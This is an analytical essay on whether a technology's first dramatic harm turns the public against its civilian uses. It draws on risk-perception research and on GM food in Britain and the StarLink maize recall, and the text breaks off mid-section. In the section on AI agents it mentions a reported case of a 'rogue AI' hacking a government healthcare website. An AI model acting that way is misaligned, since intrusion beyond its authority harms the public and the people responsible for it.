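# How a technology's first salient harmful use affects public acceptance of its civilian applications

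## The claim, the terms and the cases

Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists study why people accept some technologies and oppose others. One claim that has spread well beyond universities is that a single dramatic early harm can turn the public against a whole technology, including its harmless uses. People usually cite nuclear power as evidence for the claim, and lately they usually apply it to artificial intelligence.

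Gupta, Fischer and Frewer (2012), in *Socio-psychological determinants of public acceptance of technologies*, give a scholarly version of the claim. They write that unexpected events and accidents have acted as a signal, after which fear followed and consumers rejected the products. Their two examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and the arrival of the first genetically modified (GM) food crops. The passage carries less weight than its place in a review of 292 research papers suggests. It appears in the introduction, and the review itself counts how often researchers chose to study each influence on acceptance (perceived risk 86 times, perceived benefit 51), which does not show whether accidents lowered acceptance.

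Writers on AI put the claim more dramatically. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that public backlash after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster derailed the nuclear industry, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI by destroying trust and bringing on heavy regulation. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, uses the example of the Hindenburg, the German passenger airship that burned in 1937. Futurism quotes Wooldridge as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on", and The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) quotes Wooldridge calling such a moment for AI "very plausible". Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) repeats the argument and describes AI companies as hostages of one another,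 since the whole industry could suffer for one firm's failure.

### The argument in five premises

These versions share a structure, which is easier to test once someone has taken it apart. Call the event a salient harmful use: a use or failure of a technology that does harm, or that people widely believe does harm, and that most of the public hears about. The argument then runs:

1. People notice the event and read it as showing what the technology is. (Risk researchers speak of the event's signal value, the degree to which people take it as a warning of worse to come.)
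2. They pass the same judgement on civilian applications, meaning the ordinary commercial, medical, public-service and personal uses.
3. The judgement lasts. In the extreme case it hardens into stigma, a mark of danger that leads people to avoid the thing altogether.
4. It produces rules.
5. The attitudes and the rules together reduce adoption.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. People may hear of a fatal crash and blame the driver or the company rather than the machine. They may condemn a weapon without objecting to a crop sprayer built on the same airframe. Their anger may fade by the next election, or it may last for decades without leading to a statute because no legislator takes it up. Rules may also leave adoption unchanged or even raise it, since passengers fly partly because they trust aviation regulators.

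Some people expect that last possibility. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025), named after the space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986, predicts a disaster so public and terrible that it forces a complete rethinking of safety standards. People would notice the event and new rules would follow, but nobody need give up the technology. Those who expect a "Chernobyl" for AI also predict a disaster, but they disagree with those who expect a "Challenger" about nearly everything that would happen afterward.

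The five premises are also much less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about one in three. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but a story can sound convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

The conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false. For example, a parliament can ban a technology within weeks of an accident, while public feeling is strong, and the ban can remain in force a generation after that feeling has faded. Adoption then falls even though the public judgement did not last. Investors and insurers might also withdraw before they know what the public thinks. So a case in which one premise fails counts against the argument as people usually tell it, but what happened to the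 technology needs to be checked separately.

It is also hard to tell whether a harmful event causes opposition to a technology. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued*, a summary of case studies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Opponents of human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. These events may have created the opposition, or people who object on other grounds may cite them because they are memorable. AI Impacts says that both can be true at once and that it doesn't know how to separate them. The distinction matters for prediction because, if the event is mostly a convenient illustration, preventing it would have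 left most of the opposition in place.

### What counts as acceptance

Researchers use "acceptance" to mean several things. *Towards a cross-paradigmatic framework of the social acceptance of energy systems* (Upham, Oltra and Boso, 2015) found it used for opinions about a technology in the abstract, the position of policymakers, a town's reaction to a proposed plant and the spread of devices among households. The paper's own definition covers attitude, intention, behaviour and, where it applies, use, and it separates public acceptance from political and market acceptance. Three measures are useful for testing the claim: what people say in surveys, what rules they support or get, and how much they use the technology.

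All three measures have weaknesses. Survey answers about an unfamiliar technology can be pseudo-opinions, a term Upham and colleagues discuss for views that people form on the spot and revise as soon as they learn more. Rules reflect who has influence as well as what the majority wants, so support for a rule and the existence of a rule need separate entries. Use is the hardest to interpret. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, distinguishes a purposeful boycott from merely not buying, which may come from ignorance or lack of opportunity. Bauer also observes that technologies differ in the choices they offer. Nuclear power is largely accepted or rejected by a whole country, whereas a person can use a computer for one task and refuse it for another. Householders who dislike reactors cannot decline the electricity they produce, so figures for nuclear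 generation reflect the decisions of governments and utilities far more than those of consumers.

The measures can also move in opposite directions, so conclusions about acceptance can depend on which one is used. AI is a clear current example. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. The share who had used at least one major AI tool had risen to 72%, from 50% in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. On regulation, 59% wanted strict rules and 25% wanted as few as possible. Among people who use AI every day, 48% said they were worried about it.

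The Rutgers sample came from an online panel rather than a random draw, but surveys using other methods had similar results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the wording of the question changed. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years and 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 30, who stand out for using AI, were the most pessimistic age group. In a Quinnipiac University poll described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who believe AI does more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%.

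Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) finds that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. That is reason enough to dislike AI without any accident, so these figures should not be read as the effect of an incident. Gallup's trend also depends heavily on the starting year. The share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it was 40% in 2023.

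### Four kinds of event

People who make the claim tend to treat very different kinds of event as the same. In the passage above, Gupta and colleagues group Three Mile Island, which was an accident, with the arrival of GM crops, which was a product launch. At least four kinds of event need separating.

In deliberate misuse, someone knowingly uses a technology in a way that the law or a profession forbids. In an accident, the technology or the people running it fail and cause harm that nobody wanted. In openly intended military use, the device works as designed and a government is prepared to defend the result. In alarm without shown harm, a large part of the public comes to believe that a product is dangerous although no one has demonstrated an injury.

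The distinction matters because defenders of a technology can reply differently to each kind of case. After a deliberate misuse, they can blame the culprit and call for punishment. They can't do this after an accident, since the same equipment is probably running elsewhere under equally competent management. Military use raises no question of reliability, so it can damage civilian uses only by association. Where there is only alarm, defenders can call for evidence, though it is hard to convince people that a food is safe once they have stopped eating it. There is no obvious reason why all four should affect the public in the same way, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

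### What "first" means

The claim is about a technology's *first* harmful use, but it can be unclear which use counts as first. Nuclear power is the best example. The first harm that the general public associated with nuclear energy was the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, though most people who argue from the nuclear case begin with a reactor accident. Gupta and colleagues date public debate about nuclear technology from the Second World War. Bauer dates the first nuclear power stations to 1955 and 1956, in the Soviet Union and Britain, and traces the civilian industry's habit of secrecy to its military roots.

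The choice of starting point changes how the claim can be tested. If Hiroshima came first, the harm preceded the civilian application by a decade, so no one can compare attitudes to nuclear power stations before and after it. A defender of the claim would also have to explain why so many countries went on to build them. If the first event was Three Mile Island, in 1979, that comparison becomes possible, but on Bauer's account mass movements had been contesting nuclear power since the 1960s. Three Mile Island was also not the first reactor accident, since a reactor at Windscale in England had caught fire in 1957. The argument for choosing Three Mile Island is its fame, which is arguably the right criterion for a claim about public opinion.

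The starting point also affects which consequences people look for. The essay *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* takes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as its vivid first harm and argues that they made a later nuclear war less likely, a belief its author bases only on priors. Such an effect on the use of weapons would not show whether people were willing to have a nuclear power station nearby.

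### The cases

Other researchers have compared technologies in this way. Chamata and Winterton, for example, based their model of public acceptance of drones on earlier research on GM food and nuclear energy. The table lists six technologies with a plausible first event for each, except nuclear power, which has two.

| Technology | Candidate first event | Year | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | A scientist says on British television that modified potatoes harmed rats | 1998 | Alarm without shown harm |
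| Drones | The United States begins missile strikes from Predator drones in Afghanistan | 2001 | Openly intended military use |
| Facial recognition | Detroit police arrest Robert Williams, an innocent man, after a false match | 2020 | Accident |
| Gene editing | The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announces the birth of twins from edited embryos | 2018 | Deliberate misuse |
| Nuclear power | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima | 1945 | Openly intended military use |
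| Nuclear power | A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melts down | 1979 | Accident |
| Self-driving cars | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | 2018 | Accident |

Several entries are open to dispute. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in 2016, two years before the death in Tempe, though Autopilot only assists the driver. Facial recognition fits its label worst. The false match was an accident in the sense that it was an error, but a critic who thinks the police should never have run the search would call the episode a misuse. The six technologies are also a poor sample because people already argue about all of them.

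### AI agents

The newest candidate for such an event is an incident involving an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, so its mistakes do harm when someone relies on them. An agent runs the same sort of language model in a loop. Someone sets a goal, such as repairing a piece of software. The model outputs an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model, and the model outputs the next action. This may repeat hundreds of times before anybody looks, so a mistake such as deleting files may do harm before anyone can catch it.

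Agents are also hard to place among the four kinds of event. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a hospital's network has committed a deliberate misuse. But Bhardwaj's essay cites a case in Australia in which, it says, a "rogue AI" hacked a government healthcare website. If no one intended the intrusion, it was an accident. Yet investigators may find in the log a series of sensible steps towards a target, as they would after a deliberate attack. Neither a melting reactor nor a car that fails to brake leaves a record like that, and the public could reasonably judge such an incident either as an accident or as a deliberate misuse.

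## Why some harmful events alarm people far more than their damage would suggest

The number of deaths an event causes is not enough on its own to predict how much it will alarm people. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the radiation from Three Mile Island will probably kill nobody, although few American accidents have had such serious consequences for society. They also list well-documented hazards that drew little public interest at the time, including smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground.

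### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues began studying in the 1970s why some hazards alarm people more than their damage would suggest. They asked people to rate hazards on qualities other than death toll, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether the harm comes at once or years later. In an early study, students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk experts rated thirty activities and technologies on nine such scales. The four groups gave similar ratings, and nuclear power was at or near the bad end of all nine scales. But the students and the League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty overall, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

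Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, drew this work together with results for 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Many of the scales moved together. A hazard that people rated as uncontrollable, for example, usually got a high rating for catastrophic potential too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced most of the variation to two:

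- *Dread* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, an unfair division of risks and benefits, and a feeling of dread itself.
- *The unknown* combines harms that people cannot observe, that appear only after a delay, that are new, and that science does not yet understand.

Bicycles score low on both factors. Handguns score fairly high on dread but low on the unknown, since people understand how they kill. Nuclear power and DNA technology score high on both. Dread was the better predictor of public attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths per year much more closely.

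The same people filled in all of these rating scales, so someone who already disliked nuclear power could have rated it poorly on every one. The ratings also record how people viewed a technology at only one time, so they cannot show that an accident caused that view.

### Signal value

Slovic argues that small accidents cause an uproar because people treat them as information about the risk. In an example from Kasperson and colleagues, a train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains fail. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a DNA laboratory may lead people to think that nobody understands or controls the risk and that worse accidents will follow.

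A numerical example shows how much of this alarm is reasonable. Suppose that ten people die when a coach leaves a mountain road, and ten more die the same day when a pilotless air taxi falls into a field. Coaches have used these roads for fifty years and have had 100 such crashes, or two a year. The air taxis have just started flying. Their manufacturer promises one fatal accident in fifty years, and the public gives this promise as much weight as five years of real records, so it counts as a record of 0.1 accidents in five years.

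A simple way to update each estimate is to add the new accident to the count and divide by the years of experience. For coaches this gives 101/50, or 2.02 crashes a year, a rise of 1%. For air taxis it gives 1.1/5, or 0.22 accidents a year, which is eleven times the promised rate of 0.02. People can therefore reasonably revise their estimate much more after ten deaths in the new technology than after ten in the old one, without panicking or misunderstanding anything. But coaches still kill about nine times as many people each year, so someone who concludes that air taxis are now the greater danger would be wrong, unless far fewer people use them or the service is about to expand.

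The result depends heavily on how much people trusted the manufacturer's promise. If they had given it as much weight as fifty years of records, the accident would only have doubled their estimate, from 1/50 to 2/50. The example also leaves out dread. A coach crash can kill at most a coachload of people, whereas a reactor accident makes people think about how much larger the next one could be.

Events other than accidents can have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that the public may infer that managers are hiding something when regulators resign in protest, or that experts don't understand the hazard when scientists argue over a study. Even a statement that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks can backfire, because people may take it to mean that the managers don't care about those who will be harmed.

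### How alarm spreads

Most people never see the accident, so what they learn depends on who tells them. Kasperson and colleagues call this process the social amplification of risk. They borrow the idea from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and passes on a new version. Their term "amplification" therefore covers weakening (attenuation) as well as strengthening.

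The first stage is the transfer of information. Scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists and friends, all of whom the framework calls stations, filter the information they receive, decode it, draw inferences from it and attach values to it. This can begin as early as the risk assessment. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes in assessing the pesticide ethylene dibromide (EDB), although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

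Four features of the information matter at this stage: how much of it there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. A large number of reports can raise alarm even when they are accurate, because they remind people of earlier failures. Disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested something close to this in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* by having people read invented news stories about a local hazard. In the first two of their three experiments, readers rated the risk as greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk itself was the same.

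In the second stage, people interpret the event and respond to it. They use mental shortcuts to judge the risk, discuss it with others who mostly share their outlook, and decide whether the event is a warning. If political groups take up the issue, their members tend to interpret new information in light of their side's position. Some people then act, for example by joining a campaign or no longer buying the product.

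These responses have secondary effects, including lost sales, lawsuits, higher insurance costs and new regulation, which people also react to. Kasperson and colleagues compare the process to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the responsible company, and sometimes the rest of the industry or other technologies. Their best example is Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. Rival French producers celebrated when Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin and ordered the burning of 200 tons, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. They have much less evidence that concern spreads from one technology to another, and say only that Three Mile Island "may even have" increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

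The word "amplification" seems to imply that there was a correct, smaller risk and that experts had measured it, but Kasperson and colleagues deny this. In their view, there is no true risk that society then distorts, and a public reaction can correct a technical assessment that left out fairness, trust or indirect costs. This is only partly convincing, because they begin the same paper by asking why "relatively minor" risks cause so much concern, and they rely on the experts' judgement in calling those risks minor. The word is easier to defend if it refers only to the difference between the experts' estimate and the public response, and leaves open which of them is wrong.

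British beef is a good reason to leave open whether such alarm is excessive. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) describes how Britain destroyed hundreds of thousands of cattle after about a dozen young people died of a brain disease resembling one found in cows. Kunreuther and Slovic could not tell whether the reaction was a wild exaggeration or a public health miracle, because the science was incomplete. Scientists have since concluded that people caught the disease from infected cattle.

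### The test on 128 events

The framework is also hard to falsify, because it can explain an uproar over a small accident as amplification by the stations and a lack of response as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues partly concede this, calling their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and saying that only time will tell whether a full theory could predict public responses. Defenders can reply that narrower parts of the framework could be proved false, such as the claim that people respond more to what an event signals than to the number of casualties.

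Researchers tested such claims on real events. *Social amplification of risk: The media and public response* covers 128 hazard events and concludes that social processes substantially shape the size and nature of an event's consequences. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) give the fullest statistics in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, which analyses 108 events. They chose these from The New York Times index for 1976 to 1987, including vaccine injuries, chemical spills, air crashes and radiation leaks.

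| What they measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Physical consequences | A physicist, a chemist and a geographer agreed scores for the people exposed, the casualties, the area affected and the property damage |
| Media coverage | The number of follow-up stories in a news database, and how long they continued |
| Signal | Students read a short summary and rated how badly those in charge seemed to manage such risks, and how far the hazard threatened other people in future |
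| Public response | The same students rated their worry and their willingness to take action |
| Societal impact | A panel of twelve specialists in risk, journalism, law and politics scored the political and economic effects |

Public response was the strongest direct predictor of impact, with a coefficient of 0.50. With the other variables held constant, an event one standard deviation above average on public response tended to be half a standard deviation above average on impact. Media coverage had a coefficient of 0.32. Together with casualties and property damage, these two variables accounted for about 62% of the variation in impact, but the direct effects of casualties and damage were too small to be statistically significant.

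The scale of the event (how many people and how large an area it exposed) had no direct path to impact in the model. It worked through media coverage, through public response, and through fear of future harm, which in turn raised public response. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results gives its total effect:

(0.35 × 0.32) + (0.44 × 0.50) + (0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50) = 0.41

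Casualties had no detectable direct effect on public response. On a scale from 0 to 8, students' willingness to act was 1.15 after they read about a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people, and 5.08 after they read about the pesticide EDB in pancake mix. Perceived incompetence mattered more to an event's impact than the number of casualties did.

That last finding complicates the first premise, because people who blame incompetent managers will judge the technology itself only if they think nobody could manage it properly.

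There are several reasons to treat the numbers cautiously. Every event had already appeared in a major newspaper, so the study cannot show how often a harmful event goes unnoticed. The casualty scores were also bunched at the low end, averaging 1.71 on a nine-point scale where an air crash that killed 137 people scored 4. This makes an effect of casualties harder to detect and leaves the effect of thousands of deaths unknown. The students reported what they intended to do, and most of them probably saw none of the original coverage, so Burns and colleagues think their estimate of the media's direct effect is too high. The follow-up stories probably also included reports of hearings and lawsuits, in which case impact partly caused coverage. When the researchers repeated the exercise with new students and a new panel, the main conclusions held, but many of the coefficients changed.

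### Stigma

Kunreuther and Slovic trace stigma to negative images that have become attached to a product, place or technology. People who avoid a product because of stigma stay away even after the risk goes down. Those who only thought it had become more dangerous come back, because better evidence could lower their estimate of the risk.

Land values provide an example. At the end of 1995 the United States had an estimated 500,000 "brownfields", idle sites known or suspected to be contaminated. A rational buyer would multiply the probability of contamination by the cost of cleaning it up and deduct the result from the price. Kunreuther and Slovic report that in many cities large parcels had no market value, even where the expected benefits exceeded the expected cost of the cleanup. Ordinary caution may explain part of this, because buyers could not be sure who would have to pay for the cleanup.

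The researchers also tried to measure the images directly. They asked people to name whatever came to mind about a city, had them rate each image from −2 to +2, and added up the ratings. One respondent's ratings totaled 10 for San Diego and −7 for Las Vegas. These scores predicted where people said they would like to live and take holidays, and in one study also the holidays they actually took over the next eighteen months.

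Researchers studied whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would stigmatise Nevada. People associated such a store with "death" and "pollution", and those who had nuclear images of Nevada were much less keen to go there on holiday. But the government had been testing nuclear weapons in the state since 1951, and hundreds of explosions had produced only a modest amount of nuclear imagery. Most people apparently still associated Nevada with casinos.

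Stigma may also be short-lived. The painkiller Tylenol is still on sale, although in 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of it and killed seven people. Burns and colleagues cite an estimate that shareholders of Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, lost $2.11 billion, and that other companies selling non-prescription medicines lost about $4.06 billion. The damage spread beyond the brand, though investors may have been expecting the cost of safer packaging as much as a boycott.

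### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) add that when people express a fear in public, others hear it more often, find it more plausible and repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still.

Kuran and Sunstein give two motives for joining in the alarm. One is informational. People who know little themselves reasonably learn from what others seem to believe, but a third person may count the first two as independent witnesses when the second was only copying the first. The other motive is reputational, since people may hide their doubts to avoid looking callous or foolish. If many do so, surveys and public meetings will show more alarm than people privately feel, and the alarm could collapse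 quickly once a few doubters speak up.

Activists can start a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who try "availability entrepreneurs". Kunreuther and Slovic describe a campaign that fits the term. In the 1970s, opponents of a proposed gas terminal at Oxnard, California, used maps showing where a cloud of burning vapour might drift in different winds. Every resident could find their own house under the cloud on at least one map, and the maps gave no probabilities. Federal regulators put the chance of one scenario, with 130,000 deaths, at less than one in 10^50, a figure too small to be credible for anything people build. The legislature passed a law that ruled Oxnard out, although no accident had happened there.

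Cascades can also do good by drawing attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. Kuran and Sunstein still want to protect civil servants from sudden public demands for regulation, and to give people an accessible database of scientific findings. Under their theory, the features of an event can only partly predict its effects, because similar accidents may have very different effects depending on who speaks first and who repeats what they say.

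### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In the air taxi example, the size of the shock depended on how much people trusted the manufacturer. Slovic argued in 1993 that trust builds slowly but a single mistake can destroy it at once, a claim known as the asymmetry principle. Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, describes the survey behind this claim. Respondents read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and said how much each one, taken alone, would raise or lower their trust in the management. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it.

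The choice of a nuclear plant may have influenced the result. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, point out that people tend to believe news that agrees with what they already think, so those who distrust nuclear power will discount the good news. The good and bad news items also may not have been evenly matched, since one good item was that the plant kept good records, which people would expect of any plant. Eiser and White also report that news about a general policy affects trust more than news about a single event, so a company that changes how it operates may recover more trust than the asymmetry principle implies.

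In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate the two explanations by surveying 396 people in Britain about GM food. Bad news again had the greater effect overall, but people who already had clear views, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news outweighed good news only among people with intermediate views. Trust can also return faster than the asymmetry principle suggests. In the Eurobarometer surveys, British trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002.

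The number of undecided people is probably highest when a technology is new, which is the best reason in this research to expect the first harmful event to matter more than the fifth. For the same reason, an accident will change fewer minds if people have already taken sides.

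## Genetically modified food: rejection without a proven injury

In 1996 most British people thought the benefits of GM food slightly outweighed its risks. By the end of 1999 the public had become sceptical and disapproving, and most of the food industry had stopped using GM ingredients, although nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill. The argument's first premise is that people notice a harmful event and take it as evidence of what the technology is like. This case tests whether that premise requires actual harm.

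### How Britain turned against GM food

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the UK Parliament, reports that British shoppers received two early GM products fairly well, although some campaign groups objected. Shops sold cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996.

Two unrelated events in 1996 changed this. In March the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that beef from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease") was the likely source of the new brain disease in humans. Many observers thought the announcement had undermined confidence in food safety officials. In the autumn, soya shipments that mixed modified and ordinary beans began to arrive from North America. Until then people could choose whether to buy a few clearly labelled GM products, but most would soon be eating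 GM soya in many unlabelled foods, whether they wanted to or not.

Opposition to GM food grew for nearly two years before the television documentary that people usually treat as the start of the scare. In April 1998, the frozen food retailer Iceland decided to remove GM ingredients from its own-label products. The Prince of Wales called for a public debate in June, and English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, called for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting in July. Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said in the August documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. The institute suspended him for announcing results that other scientists had not reviewed.

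The real uproar came six months later, after The Guardian published a letter from about twenty scientists supporting Pusztai on 12 February 1999. For more than a week, GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television. Durant and Lindsey argue that the letter triggered the uproar but was not its underlying cause. An environmental organisation had arranged the letter, several newspapers were already campaigning against GM food, and the opposition party had just broken with a long political consensus in favour of biotechnology. They think another trigger might have worked just as well.

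Their count of newspaper articles partly supports this view. In January 1999, before the uproar, about a third of the articles on GM food in the campaigning newspapers were commentary, while the other newspapers printed no commentary on it. Science reporters never wrote more than 15% of the news stories, and political correspondents wrote the largest share. A quarter of the January articles also mentioned BSE or a related term, compared with 13% over the whole five months. Durant and Lindsey say this strongly confirms that BSE helped bring on the debate. It shows that journalists connected the two subjects, but it is weaker evidence that their readers did.

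As a result, acceptance fell on all three measures. Public opinion worsened, the British government tightened its rules, and manufacturers and shops withdrew GM ingredients. The EU also informally stopped approving new GM products until 2004.

### What the potato and butterfly studies found

Pusztai's team had fed rats potatoes containing a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. Some rats ate them for 10 days and others for 110. The Royal Society sent the available data to six independent reviewers, and its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) concluded that nobody should draw conclusions from the work.

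The most serious problem was the diet. The GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the unmodified ones, so in the long experiment the researchers gave the rats that ate them extra protein to prevent starvation. Any difference between the groups could have come from the lower protein content or a poor supplement rather than the inserted gene. The researchers also apparently knew which diet each rat had eaten when they took their measurements, which can cause unconscious bias. And they made many comparisons between small groups. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, twenty comparisons will produce one false alarm on average even if the food is harmless.

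Pusztai told the Royal Society that more information existed but did not supply it. In October 1999 The Lancet published a paper based on the work, *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (Ewen and Pusztai, 1999). It reported effects on the rats' stomachs and intestines, and was not about the immune damage that Pusztai had described on television. Times Higher Education reported that two of the paper's reviewers were among those who criticised the decision to publish it. According to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*, the society's main objections were that the study used too few animals and still had no control group on a low-protein diet. The society had never claimed to have proved the potatoes safe, and said in its June review that no one could categorically rule out harm from genetic modification.

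The second famous study was better science, though people drew too much from it. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) tested pollen from Bt maize, which contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. In a laboratory, they fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with this pollen. These caterpillars ate less, grew more slowly and died more often than caterpillars on leaves with ordinary pollen or none. A later review, *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, reports that after four days their survival rate was about half that of the caterpillars given ordinary pollen.

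Critics asked whether the same thing would happen in a field. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects in a scornful page titled *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies* that the researchers never measured how much pollen the caterpillars ate, that maize sheds pollen for only a small part of the caterpillars' feeding period, and that the pollen contained ground-up plant tissue. Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000), in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, used leaves on which pollen had settled naturally in a maize field, so the first and last objections apply less easily to their study. After 48 hours, 20% of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen had died, compared with 3% on leaves without pollen and none on leaves with ordinary pollen. These results did not show how many wild caterpillars eat such leaves, which American regulators and the industry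 then set out to study together.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still assesses the risk to butterflies and moths from the one type of Bt maize it monitors in European fields. In its *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report*, the agency calls this risk largely hypothetical because nobody has identified a species sensitive enough to be in danger, but adds that data on non-pest species are limited. It recommends planting the maize at least 20 metres from protected habitats.

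The butterfly study is also a clear example of signal value. Regulators already knew that a protein designed to kill the caterpillars of maize pests could kill other caterpillars, and had considered the risk to endangered species. They therefore learned little about the protein from the result, much less than people who had heard only that the crop was harmless.

### Fear subsided but the sense of benefit did not return

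*The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) uses data on British attitudes from before, during and after the heavy press coverage of spring 1999. Such data are unusual because researchers can rarely predict a scare early enough to measure opinion before it starts. Perceived risk rose with the coverage and fell again when it declined. Perceived benefit also fell, but it did not recover. The paper describes this loss as apparently permanent, while *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently*, a later paper that cites it, says only that the loss lasted at least a year.

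Suppose, for illustration, that in 1996 a shopper gives GM food 5 out of 10 for benefit and 4 for risk, and buys it because the benefit score is higher. At the height of the scare, the risk score rises to 7 and the benefit score falls to 3. A year later the risk score is back at 4, but the benefit score is still 3. The shopper is no more afraid than in 1996 but still won't buy the food, because benefit originally exceeded risk by only one point and a small permanent loss of perceived benefit was enough to reverse that.

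A shopper who still avoids genetically modified food after no longer fearing it may simply see no reason to buy it, although the behaviour alone could look like stigma. In that case, further reassurance about safety would do little to change what the shopper buys, but a cheaper or better product might.

Frewer and colleagues also found that the coverage did not affect trust in the institutions that regulate food. That is surprising if trust is as easy to destroy as the asymmetry principle implies, but BSE may have already reduced that trust. In a poll in early February 1999, before the Guardian letter, most people said they did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety.

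Other surveys suggest that concern about GM food rose sharply but that firm opposition did not become universal. Just Food reported that, according to the research company Mintel, the share of British consumers who named GM food as their greatest food worry rose from 36% in 1998 to 47% in 1999. Four years later, MORI's *GM Food*, a survey of 1,363 people in Britain, found 36% against GM food, 13% in favour and 39% neither for nor against it. By then so few shops sold GM food that the views of the undecided had little effect on sales.

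### StarLink and the American market

The United States had its own food scare in 2000, with a firmer basis in one respect than the scare over Pusztai's potatoes. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency had licensed StarLink, a variety of Bt maize, only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergic reactions in some people. On 18 September 2000 The Washington Post reported traces of it in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 food products, and importers in Japan and South Korea, where StarLink had no approval for food or feed, also found it in their supplies.

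Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American maize land, but grain from different farms mixes in elevators, lorries and ships. Between April and September 2000, 67% of tested feed maize shipments bound for Japan contained StarLink. Tests could also miss it in a cargo where one kernel in a thousand was StarLink, with a probability of about 9%.

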